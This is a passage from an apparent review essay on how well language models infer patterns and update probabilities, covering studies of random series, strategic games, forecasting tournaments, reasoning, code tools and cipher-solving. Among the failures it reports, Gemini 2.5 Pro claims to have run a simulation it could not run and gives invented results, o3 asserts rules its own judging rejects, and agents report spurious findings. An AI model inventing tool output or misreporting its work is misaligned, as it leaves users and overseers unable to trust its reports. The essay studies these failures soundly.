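| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 69% | 70% | 37% | 46% |

The original prompt's instruction to "explain the regularity" implied that there was one. Four models made far fewer errors on random series when told they could reject that assumption, so their first answers are poor evidence of what they would have concluded from the numbers alone. Gemini's error rate did not fall. With the original prompt, reasoning models did better than the others but still invented rules for about half the random series or more.

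Many of these rules don't fit the numbers in the prompt. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed reversing each number's digits and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. This correctly turns 54 into 74, but it then turns 74 into 18 instead of 24. When o3 judged 100 of its own answers on random series, it rejected 48. Ishikawa and colleagues infer that o3 can assert rules it recognises as wrong. But the judging prompt included a description of how the series had been generated, which o3 didn't have when it wrote the rules.

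The error rates may also understate how often models imagined a rule, because the researchers accepted any rule that fitted all five numbers. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 described two interleaved series, one falling by 27 and the other rising by 24. The first four numbers determine the rule's two starting values and two steps, so only the fifth number tests it. A random number from 1 to 99 has about a 1 in 99 chance of passing, and someone who tries a hundred such rules should expect to find one that works. A Bayesian would spread the prior over all those rules and would not be much more confident in this one than in the numbers being random.

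### Tests on larger sets of data

Five numbers are very little evidence, so tests with more data better show whether a model can tell a pattern from noise. These tests still need a clear right answer, which is a difficulty for *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026). The study gave nine models 18 good and 8 bad acts by members of one community, and 9 good and 4 bad acts by members of another, then asked them to choose a teammate. The proportion of good acts was the same in both communities, but the models chose the smaller one only 15 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for people.

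The researchers call this an illusory association between the larger group and good behaviour. But an observer with a uniform prior would estimate the chance of a good act at 19/28 (0.68) in the larger community and 10/15 (0.67) in the smaller one, so she should choose the larger community every time if she wants the better teammate. Four models still preferred the larger community in a variant where it had a slightly lower share of good acts. That choice is also correct for an observer whose prior adds three good and three bad acts to each community's counts.

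Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* by shuffling the values in each column of a dataset, which destroys any real relationship between the columns. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, which can write and run code, answer yes-or-no questions about 11 real datasets and their shuffled copies, with 100 runs of each.

For five datasets, the agent consistently leaned towards yes on the real data and answered clearly differently on the shuffled copies. For another five, it leaned towards no on average. For the last, it leaned towards yes, but its answers overlapped too much with its answers on noise. The agent could therefore usually separate signal from noise over many runs, but a single run was less reliable. The researchers also saw it overinterpret weak results and rely on whichever statistical test was most favourable.

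Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, simulated the data, so the truth was known in every case. Four agents that could run code analysed 700 months of investment returns and eight possible predictors. In 110 samples, none of the predictors worked. The agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 still reported in 34 per cent of these samples that it could beat the historical average, as did the agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol in 16 per cent, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44 per cent and Qwen3-32B in 35 per cent. A standard statistical test, corrected for the number of predictors it tried, gave a false alarm in 8 per cent.

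The three commercial agents also found more of the real predictors when these were stronger. When Liu loosened the standard test until it gave as many false alarms as each agent, the test found about as many real predictors as that agent did. The agents were therefore not clearly worse than the test at telling signal from noise, and their false alarms seem to come from accepting weak evidence. Qwen3-32B was worse, and reported success almost as often when there was no predictor as when there was one.

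### Does one prior explain both errors?

A prior that favours familiar rules over both randomness and unfamiliar rules could make a model miss unfamiliar rules and see familiar ones in random sequences. Networks can acquire such a prior. When Li and colleagues continued training small transformers on games without intervals, the networks' implied prior for an interval fell from one in four to about one in 25 million. They then recognised intervals as slowly as a Bayesian with the same prior would.

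This account works best for series that are almost regular. Given 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 said that each number is 8 more than the one before. The researchers had made the series by following that rule and then changing the last number from 33 to 32, so o3's only mistake was to ignore the last number. Treating labels that don't fit a threshold rule as errors is a similar mistake.

Priors explain the other results less well. A rule that the data contradict, such as o3's digit reversals, has zero posterior probability under any prior unless the learner also allows for errors in the data. A low prior probability for intervals also doesn't reproduce the language models' weak and nearly flat response to them.

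Failing to check a rule against all the evidence might explain more of the results. For 5, 8, 14, 24, 31, GPT-4.1 proposed alternately adding 3 and 6, which fits the first three numbers and none of the rest. In the threshold game, the models responded to whether there were odd labels but made little use of where they were. The two studies used different models and very different questions, so it is only a guess that the same weakness caused both results.

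If the cause were a prior, or a standard of evidence that is too lenient or too strict, changing it should reduce one error and increase the other. Liu found this trade-off. All three commercial agents reported success more often when told that earlier research had found a real signal, and less often when told that success was very unlikely. On the same data, Opus 5.5 reported success 61 per cent of the time with the first prompt and 32 per cent with the second.

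In another experiment, Liu told the agents to report success only if the result would pass a test at the 5 per cent level after correcting for everything they had tried. The last column of the table shows roughly how many real predictors the standard test finds when it is about as strict as the agents became.

| Agent | False alarms, before and after | Real predictors found, before and after | Found by a similarly strict test |
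|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% | 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% | 25% |

A stricter standard of evidence is enough to explain the change in Opus 5.5. The comparison is rougher for Sol and Terra, because they raised too few false alarms for Liu to match the test to them exactly. But both missed more real predictors than the test did, so the instruction seems to have made them more cautious and also worse at using the evidence.

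## Does a model act on what it has inferred?

Models don't always use what they have inferred in their next answer or decision. In the threshold game, most models almost never chose to expand, even when their predictions had moved towards an interval. Other researchers have found similar gaps between inference and action in games, recommendations and medical advice, where a model has to infer something about a person and then use it.

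A small game shows what using a belief involves. Two players choose A or B at the same time, and the first player wins the points in this table.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 8 | 2 |
| Player plays B | 4 | 6 |

Suppose the player thinks the opponent will play A with probability 0.7. Playing A is then worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points on average, and playing B is worth 4.6. A is the best response to this belief, so she should play A every time.

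### Beliefs about opponents

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B) play games of this kind. The models saw the payoffs and up to 30 earlier rounds against an opponent who played A with a fixed, hidden probability. They also played a simple form of three-player poker, in which each player holds one card from a deck of twenty, and The Chameleon, a party game in which every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and those who know the word try to work out who doesn't.

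The researchers measured beliefs in two ways. They asked the model about the hidden fact to get its stated belief. To get its internal belief, they recorded the network's activity just before the model chose a move and trained a linear readout to predict the hidden fact from that activity. Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they had to use a cruder readout.

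This comparison favours the internal beliefs, because the researchers trained the readout on many games with the answers supplied, while the model had no such training. To check that the readout wasn't doing the inference itself, they trained a similar predictor directly on the payoffs and past moves. This predictor was nearly as good as the readout at estimating how often the opponent played A, which requires little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at identifying which of two described types an opponent belonged to, whereas the readout did better than chance. The network had therefore inferred something about the opponent's type that could not simply be read from the list of moves.

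These beliefs followed the evidence less closely as the games went on. In one example, the prompt described an opponent who plays A either 28 or 63 per cent of the time. Each A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the 63 per cent type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, whether it comes in round 1 or round 20. Sobotka and colleagues used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to correlate such expected updates with the actual ones. The correlation started higher for internal beliefs than for stated ones, but by round 10 the correlation for internal beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value. In poker and The Chameleon, it fell that far by the third turn. Llama's internal updates were about the right size in the early rounds and too small later.

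One possible explanation is that the networks track the share of As but not the number of rounds. Three As in five rounds favour the second type by about 3 to 1, while twelve in twenty, the same share, favour it by about 80 to 1. Each new move also changes the share less as the game goes on, so beliefs based on the share alone would move too little in later rounds. Sobotka and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the coin experiments in which long records counted for barely more than short ones.

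The problem also appears outside small open models. In GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers could measure only stated beliefs, and updates to those beliefs also became weaker and less coherent over the rounds. The decline was slower in GPT-5 and Claude, which reasoned before answering.

In ordinary poker, an opponent's bets are evidence about their hidden cards. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain, 2026) compared 1,084 beliefs stated by Llama 3.1 70B with two references, one that used only the cards and one that also applied Bayes' rule to the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the first, as if it mostly ignored the betting, but the difference in distance was small (0.014 on a scale from 0 to about 1).

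The model also gave weak hands a probability of 17 per cent when the reference gave them 66 per cent. Its updates to the opponent's actions were three to six times too large and had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06.

A regression slope is the correlation multiplied by the relative size of the updates, so Ilanyan and Jain's figures imply a slope of only about 0.2 to 0.4. A slope below 1 in the other game results can therefore come from either small updates or large, noisy ones.

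### Worse moves than the beliefs support

Sobotka and colleagues next calculated how many points each model would have won by always playing the best response to its own internal belief. That strategy would have scored more points than the model's actual play in about 95 per cent of 1,000 games.

That figure makes the models look worse than they were. The researchers scored a model by the probabilities it gave to each move, so a model that chose the better move with probability 0.99 would still count as falling short. Average payoffs are more informative. Llama achieved only 34 per cent of the possible improvement over random play, about the same as a player who chose the better move two thirds of the time. If it had always chosen the best response to its internal beliefs, it would have won 96 per cent of the points it was missing. The conclusion held when the researchers scored only each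 model's most probable move, and also when they used stated beliefs.

A failure to use beliefs can't explain all of this, because many of the games required no belief about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half the games one move is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example prompt, B earns more than A whether the opponent plays A (9.6 points to 4.2) or B (7.9 to 4.4). A model that plays A in this game has misread or ignored the payoffs.

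Llama also had a strong preference for the letter A. It often gave the best move a probability above 0.9 when that move was called A, but a much lower one when it was called B. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

Two further experiments directly tested the link between belief and action. In the first, the researchers altered the network's activity to shift its internal belief about the opponent. The model's moves shifted in the expected direction in around 70 per cent of games, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In the second, they wrote the internal belief into the prompt. The model's moves changed a great deal, but it did not reliably win more points. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that the model has difficulty working out which move is best for a given belief.

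Choosing the best move given a belief takes simple arithmetic, and newer models are better at it. GPT-5.4 mini would have done better by playing the best response to its own stated beliefs in only 8.5 per cent of games with two moves, but in 28.1 per cent of games with three. Smolin and Wilder similarly found that a strong model's stated probability predicts most of its decisions.

A model can also act well without forming the belief that seems necessary. In the hardest version of the game, the two types of opponent differed only in their payoffs, so a model had to derive each type's strategy before it could tell them apart. The readout identified the type least accurately in this version, yet Llama chose the best response 94 per cent of the time. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves, which would be enough to choose well.

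### A map that goes unused

A belief can also guide one kind of answer without affecting another. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned common, unrelated words to the squares of a grid, took a random walk over it, and listed the word at each step. Earlier research had found that, over a long enough walk, a network's internal representations of the words come to match the layout, with neighbouring words close together. The researchers confirmed this in four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

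The models then had to give a word that could come next. When the walk was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it, they reliably chose a neighbouring square. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new reply, and longer walks did not help. The representations matched the grid equally well in both cases.

In a harder task, the models saw the walk followed by examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. Their accuracy reached about 40 per cent on a four-by-four grid and was generally lower on a larger one. For a rule that moved only one square, guessing a neighbour would have been right 33 per cent of the time on the smaller grid. When the researchers instead listed every word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 per cent, so they could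 find the rule from the examples. The models' representations of the words also matched the grid during the walk, but they matched it less closely when the same words appeared in the examples, where the models needed the map.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues showed that models use encoded beliefs to predict the next symbol. Lepori and colleagues found that such information can be much less available when the prompt switches to a different question. This difference may help explain why models predict hidden Markov sequences well but struggle to name the player of a game.

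They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, all of which reasoned before answering. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The models had ample evidence of the grid's layout, since a five-by-five grid has 40 links between neighbouring squares and a walk of 1,500 words crosses each of them about 37 times.

It is less clear that these models had a map and failed to use it. The two Gemini models may have failed to work out the layout, since they applied the rule almost perfectly when given the coordinates. When asked what had generated the walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but placing all 25 words correctly is much harder than recognising a grid. The role of reasoning was also unclear, because removing it made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse but sometimes made the smaller Flash model better.

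### Tastes, quarrels and symptoms

BayesBench tested whether inference helps with more practical predictions, using the same seven Llama and Qwen models as in its coin experiment. In the first task, a model read one user's ratings of 50 films, then had to say which of four described types the user belonged to and predict the user's rating of another film. The researchers replaced titles with neutral labels so the model could not rely on what it knew about films. The table gives the average total variation distance from the Bayesian reference.

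| Model | Belief about the user's type | Prediction of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The models that were better at inferring the type were mostly worse at predicting the rating. Samanta and colleagues see this as a gap between inferring something and using it, but the measure may exaggerate the gap because it penalises extreme probabilities even when the model favours the right rating. Suppose the reference gives one to five stars probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent. A model that gives each rating 20 per cent has a distance of 0.20 from the reference, while a model that puts everything on three stars, the most likely rating, has a distance of 0.60. Larger models may have been penalised in this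 way, since they gave extreme probabilities in the coin task, which used the same lettered answer format.

The reference also had an advantage because it used the full spread of ratings for each type and film. The models were given only the averages, and the spread can't be recovered from those.

A better test is to ask the model for the rating and tell it the user type it had inferred to be most likely. This should not help a model that already makes full use of what it has inferred. It helped some of the models, but the gains were modest and uneven.

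In the second task, models judged 100 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Each model either read the facts one at a time or learned them in conversation with a simulated writer. In conversation, models gave a lower probability that the writer was at fault, especially early on. This made them less accurate when readers had blamed the writer and more accurate when readers had not. The larger models mostly corrected the bias as they got more facts, but the smaller ones tended to keep it.

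Whether the simulated writer was neutral, apologetic or defensive made no significant difference to the final verdicts, but it did change the replies. In cases where the writer was at fault, models pushed back against the writer's self-blame in 6 to 20 per cent of replies to apologetic writers, compared with at most 5 per cent of replies to the others. One model told an apologetic writer that they had done nothing wrong. Users see the reply but not the verdict, so a model can reach a reasonable verdict and still leave the user with the wrong impression.

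In the third task, medical triage, a simulated patient described symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down, or insisted on a self-diagnosis. The model had to judge whether the case was an emergency, urgent, fit for observation or routine. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80, but the error in their urgency judgments stayed roughly the same throughout. As with the film ratings, stating the inferred style in the question reduced the error for several models.

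Even with accurate patients, models classed 54 to 95 per cent of urgent cases as emergencies. A doctor might sensibly do this as a precaution. If missing an emergency is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth sending a patient to hospital when the probability of an emergency is only 5 per cent. But the models were asked how urgent the case was, and caution can't explain why larger models tended to move observation cases down to routine.

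With accurate patients, conversation also made triage worse for five of the seven models, which gave the right category a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower at the end of a conversation than after reading the facts. The two largest models showed no clear difference. These last two tasks have no exact reference, because nobody can calculate the likelihood of a paragraph about a quarrel or a stomach ache. They show that the form of the conversation changes the answers, but they don't establish how much an ideal observer's answers would have changed.

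### How bots forecast as well as professionals

These failures seem hard to reconcile with how well AI systems now forecast real events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots answer questions about the coming months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. It compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they trailed by 0.26 points in the summer, a statistical tie. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

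Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records, although the human forecasts date from 2024. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, which could bias that judgment, but a bot also led the public leaderboard of the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August.

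This is partly because the controlled tests often use small or old models, while tournament bots can use the best available. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also updated less coherently as the games went on, so age isn't the whole explanation.

The tasks are different too. Metaculus (2026) notes that its normal bot tournaments do not require updating. A bot can collect everything relevant and form one estimate, without having to remember what it believed last week or change that belief by the right amount. Much of the skill is finding good information and knowing how often similar events have happened, and language models are well suited to both.

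A bot's forecasts also depend on more than its underlying model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) ranks models on a fixed prompt, but its tournaments are for bots that developers build themselves. A developer can have a bot average several forecasts and correct them for past overconfidence. Averaging cancels errors that differ between forecasts, and the correction could repair the kind of overconfidence that models showed in the coin and triage tasks. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a bot combining Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a news service came 33rd of 1,130, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), while the system built by de Neufville's company came third. Averaging alone wasn't enough to match the professionals in the summer tournament, where Wilson's pool of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points.

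Finally, the outcomes of real events give only an imprecise measure of errors in probability. Suppose a forecaster says 70 per cent for events whose correct probability is 80 per cent. This worsens a logarithmic score by 0.026 per question on average, but luck makes the loss vary by about 0.22 from one question to the next. It would take around 280 such questions for the average loss to reach twice its standard error, and the professionals in the spring tournament answered 99. A coin experiment can reveal a ten-point error from a single prompt because the correct probability is known.

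A forecasting tournament measures how well a complete system handles real uncertainty, without a supplied list of hypotheses. Controlled tests measure particular steps, such as whether a system changes a belief by the right amount after one observation, often in artificial settings. Good tournament results are strong evidence that a system can reach useful probabilities, but they reveal little about how it would respond to each new piece of news. Metaculus' Market Pulse tournaments come closer to testing this because bots have to keep updating their forecasts while a question is open, but nobody knows exactly how far a given piece of news should have moved the forecast.

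### Where the errors matter most

Long conversations differ most from the conditions in which forecasting bots do well. Evidence arrives in pieces, the model's own replies stay in the prompt, and an early mistake can influence what follows. The weakening updates in the games and the bias towards the writer in the Reddit disputes are problems of this kind. Giving a model all the evidence in one message may avoid some of these problems. In the coin experiment, the smaller models' predictions changed most when the flips came in one message instead of many.

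Small, repeated signals are also risky, because they are useful only when added together. Suppose a tutoring program is checking whether a pupil has a particular misunderstanding, and each of her twenty answers is 1.2 times as likely if she has it as if she doesn't. If the two possibilities were equally likely at first, the probability that she has it should rise to 97 per cent. A model that makes only half of each update in log-odds reaches 86 per cent. No single update looks badly wrong, but a program that is supposed to act at 95 per cent won't act.

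The errors are easiest to overlook when a decision depends on a probability but the developers check only the model's best guess. Suppose a cheap medical test is worth ordering whenever the chance of a disease is above 5 per cent. For patients whose chance is 10 per cent, one model estimates 10 per cent and another estimates 2 per cent. Both would answer "no" if asked whether such a patient has the disease and would be right nine times in ten, but only the first would order the test.

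## Do reasoning, tools or training repair the updating?

A developer whose model estimates 2 per cent where it should estimate 10 can let the model reason before it answers, give it software to calculate with, or train it further. Reasoning and software should help if the model's problem is a lack of computation. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. If the prompt asks for only a number, the model has to work out every likelihood, multiply by the priors and rescale within that limit. In reasoning mode, it can write down one intermediate result and use it to get the next. Reasoning helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash name the players in the rock-paper-scissors experiment.

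### Doing the sums in writing

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal tested this explanation with two games. One is Twenty Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Nobody can write down the true likelihoods for every animal and question, so the researchers used the model's own. They asked it how probable each answer was for each candidate animal, multiplied those probabilities, and compared the product with the belief the model gave after seeing all the answers together.

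The other game, ProteinWorld, has an external reference. Each world has eight invented proteins with eight invented properties, so a model can't rely on facts it learned in training. The model chooses one of six laboratory tests, receives the result, and gives a probability for each protein. The prompt contains the prior, the distribution of each property within each protein, and the relation between properties and test results.

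A smaller example with four equally likely proteins shows what the model has to calculate. A test measures one property at −1.47. For the protein Xylocorein, this property follows a bell curve with mean −0.78 and variance 0.43, so the density at the measured value is 0.354. The density is 0.012 for Nebulase and almost zero for the other two proteins. Rescaling the densities to sum to 1 gives Xylocorein a posterior probability of 0.967 and Nebulase 0.033.

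With reasoning off, Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, ruled out the two impossible proteins and gave the other two probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357. The right protein got the higher probability, but the log-odds between the two shifted only about a sixth as far as they should have. With reasoning on, the model calculated the densities one at a time and got the exact answer.

Five open models played full games. Without reasoning, every model finished with a probability on the true answer that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal agent's. This gap reflects badly chosen questions and tests as well as bad updates, because the ideal agent also chose its own questions and tests. The two kinds of error are connected, since the most informative test depends on what the agent already believes.

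Reasoning mode reduced the gap in all three models that had one. In ProteinWorld, their posteriors became nearly exact however many results they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal agent throughout. The improvement was smaller in Twenty Questions, although Gemma's beliefs stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions. After reaching the correct posterior, the models often wasted thousands of tokens checking it, and some ran out of space before they had finished rescaling.

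### Calculating with code

In the harder version of ProteinWorld, a protein's properties depend on one another in complicated ways. To get the likelihood of a test result y, the model must average over every possible combination of properties a:

p(y | protein) = ∫ p(y | a) p(a | protein) da

This integral has no formula, so it is usually estimated by Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws many simulated samples of each protein and averages the probability of the observed result over them.

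Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the problem as needing a simulation. But with no way to run code, it described running one and reported made-up results. The researchers then told it not to simulate, and finally gave it a Python environment. The table shows its posteriors after two test results in an example with four proteins.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
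|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

The two zeros in the third column are serious errors, because no later evidence can raise them. Gemini had reasoned from the average value of one property and ignored its variation. When it could use code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein. The researchers attributed the remaining differences to sampling noise, but a million samples should leave errors well below one percentage point, so some of the difference may come from the reference, which was also a simulation. Across all the harder games, code nearly eliminated the gap between Gemini and the ideal agent.

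Not every reasoning model invents simulation output. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it could not run code and went straight to a rough calculation by hand.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models still need outside software to manage their beliefs. BED-LLM, an earlier system for Twenty Questions, uses a model only to answer small questions, such as whether the answer would be yes for a given animal, and combines the results itself. With three 2026 reasoning models, a single prompt describing the procedure worked about as well as BED-LLM.

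This is strong evidence that a lack of computation causes many of the errors, at least when the problem is fully specified. ProteinWorld gives the model the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihoods, so it tests calculation much more than discovery. A scientist studying a real protein would first have to work out which explanations to consider.

### Probabilities that guarantee a loss

A model's probabilities can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 50 per cent chance of no rain. She should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 50p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends £1.10 and gets £1 back, so she loses 10p whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and it is possible only against someone whose probabilities break the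 basic rules of probability.

Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of real events, with ten scenarios for each of three rules. The table gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered each question in a separate conversation.

| Rule | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% |
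| A stricter condition cannot be more probable | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | Russia controls at least 75%: 80% |
| Rewording a question should not change the answer | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

When the researchers asked the questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half the scenarios. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios.

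If a model's earlier answer of 35 per cent is in the conversation, it can get 65 per cent for the opposite by subtraction. Good results within one conversation therefore show that the model can apply the rules, but not that it had a stable belief beforehand. In separate conversations, the model has no access to its earlier answers, and each answer is partly random. The researchers counted every inconsistency as a violation, however small, and each scenario for the second rule had six thresholds that had to be in order. Small random variations could therefore cause many of the violations, though not differences as large as the one for Taiwan.

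An agent that works on a problem over many conversations should therefore keep a written record of its probabilities, as the researchers recommend. But consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A model that gave a blockade a 99 per cent chance and no blockade a 1 per cent chance would pass the first test even if a blockade were very unlikely.

### Finding a rule that nobody has listed

In the card game Eleusis, one player makes up a secret rule about which cards are allowed, and the others try to discover it by playing cards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, turned the game into a benchmark with 26 rules and tested 15 reasoning models from seven developers. Some rules were simple, such as "only red cards". Others depended on earlier cards, such as one requiring the rank to go up after a red card and down after a black one.

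On each of up to 30 turns, the model plays a card, learns whether the hidden rule allows it, and writes down its best guess at the rule with a confidence from 0 to 10. It can then formally submit that guess. The model loses one point for each turn it waits and two for each wrong submission. If its guess is right with probability p, submitting gains one point over waiting with probability p and loses two with probability 1 − p, so the model should submit when p is above two thirds.

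The best models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 17 points per round. Even a perfect player couldn't reach the maximum of 30, because she would need some turns to experiment. The models were usually far too confident. Rules they gave 80 per cent confidence were often right only about 20 per cent of the time. A guess with a 20 per cent chance of success loses 1.4 points on average. Many models limited their losses by guessing only when they reported very high confidence.

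GPT-5.2 Pro had the opposite problem and waited too long to answer, even though its confidence was well calibrated. It made only 0.13 wrong guesses per round, but after finding the right rule it took 4.6 turns on average to submit it.

A poor prior could explain some of the overconfidence. A player who expects simple, familiar rules will be too sure of them if the designers have included many unusual ones. The models found "only face cards" easier than "only aces, twos and threes", although the two rules are equally complicated when written as computer code. But a player who says 80 per cent when the right answer is 20 has the odds wrong by a factor of 16, so the prior would have to be badly wrong to explain the whole error. The benchmark has no exact posterior, so its results can't separate a poor prior from poor updating.

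Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that reasoning can even make models worse at discovering hidden rules. They invented variants of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game, and gave models short records of play without the rules. Each game mixed ordinary rules with special ones, such as a poker rule that a hand of five prime numbers beats three of a kind.

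Most models identified ordinary rules more than 90 per cent of the time. On special rules, the four reasoning models consistently did worse than the four non-reasoning models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 identified one special chess rule 55 to 65 per cent of the time, while their reasoning counterparts did so less than 25 per cent of the time. In the poker example, OpenAI's o3 reasoned for over two and a half minutes and concluded that hands with fewer repeated cards always win.

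However, the researchers compared different models rather than the same models with reasoning switched on and off. They paired DeepSeek-V3 with a much smaller 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Grok-2 with Grok-3-Mini. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also judged whether each answer matched the true rule. The results show that these reasoning models were poor at finding unusual rules, but not that reasoning was the cause.

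Jin and colleagues explain the failures with a simple model of reasoning. Let m be the current belief and y* the correct answer. At each step k, the belief moves to

mₖ = mₖ₋₁ + γₖ[αₖ(y* − mₖ₋₁) + εₖ]

Here γ is the size of the step, ε is random error in answering a sub-question, and α measures whether the sub-question was useful. The step tends to move the belief closer to the truth when α is positive and further away when α is negative, which happens when the model asks itself a misleading question.

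The researchers conclude that error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, so there is an ideal length. But this doesn't follow if the steps are all equally good. Suppose each step halves the remaining error and adds noise with a variance of 0.0625. Starting from 1, the average squared error falls to 0.31, 0.14 and 0.10, then levels off at about 0.08. Longer reasoning does harm only if the later steps are worse than the earlier ones. This could happen if a model adopts a wrong idea early and spends its remaining steps elaborating it.

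The experiments fit this version of the explanation. Accuracy improved when the researchers guided how the models chose sub-questions, answered them and summarised the result, partly by limiting output length. With this guidance, o3 found the rule about prime numbers. GPT-5's success on three-state machines similarly depended on a description of the kind of rule to look for. In the threshold game, intervals almost never came up in Qwen3-8B's long reasoning. Reasoning is evidently more reliable for comparing hypotheses than for thinking of the right one.

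### Ciphers as hidden rules

Most of these discovery results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since found hidden rules that people had missed for centuries. AFP reported in The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) that Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, and had to learn very little about codebreaking. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model worked from one blurry scan and had to transcribe the symbols as well as decipher them.

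Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. A list compiled beforehand gives some idea of the success rate because it includes the failures that reports of single successes leave out. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data.

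A cipher is in some ways an ideal problem for a system that can search for a long time. A simple cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but a wrong key turns almost any message into gibberish, so about 30 letters of English are usually enough to single out the right one. A solver can propose part of a key, see whether words begin to appear, and try again. It doesn't need accurate probabilities along the way, because it can tell from the final text whether the key is right. In Eleusis, by contrast, a wrong rule can fit every card so far, and checking it uses up a turn.

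In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) similarly says that AI is good at tasks with a lot of searching and testing. He is discussing a 370-year-old cipher that Claude Fable 5.1 worked on for 44 minutes. He accepts the solution, although a reader's comment links to an attempted refutation. These results are good evidence that current models can find hidden structure without a list of candidate rules, but nobody recorded how confident the models were in the keys they rejected, so we can't judge calibration from the ciphers.

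### Imitating an ideal updater

The remaining remedy is training, which could help even when a model has to answer immediately. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate a program that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The model recommends flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, it picks one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one the user wanted.

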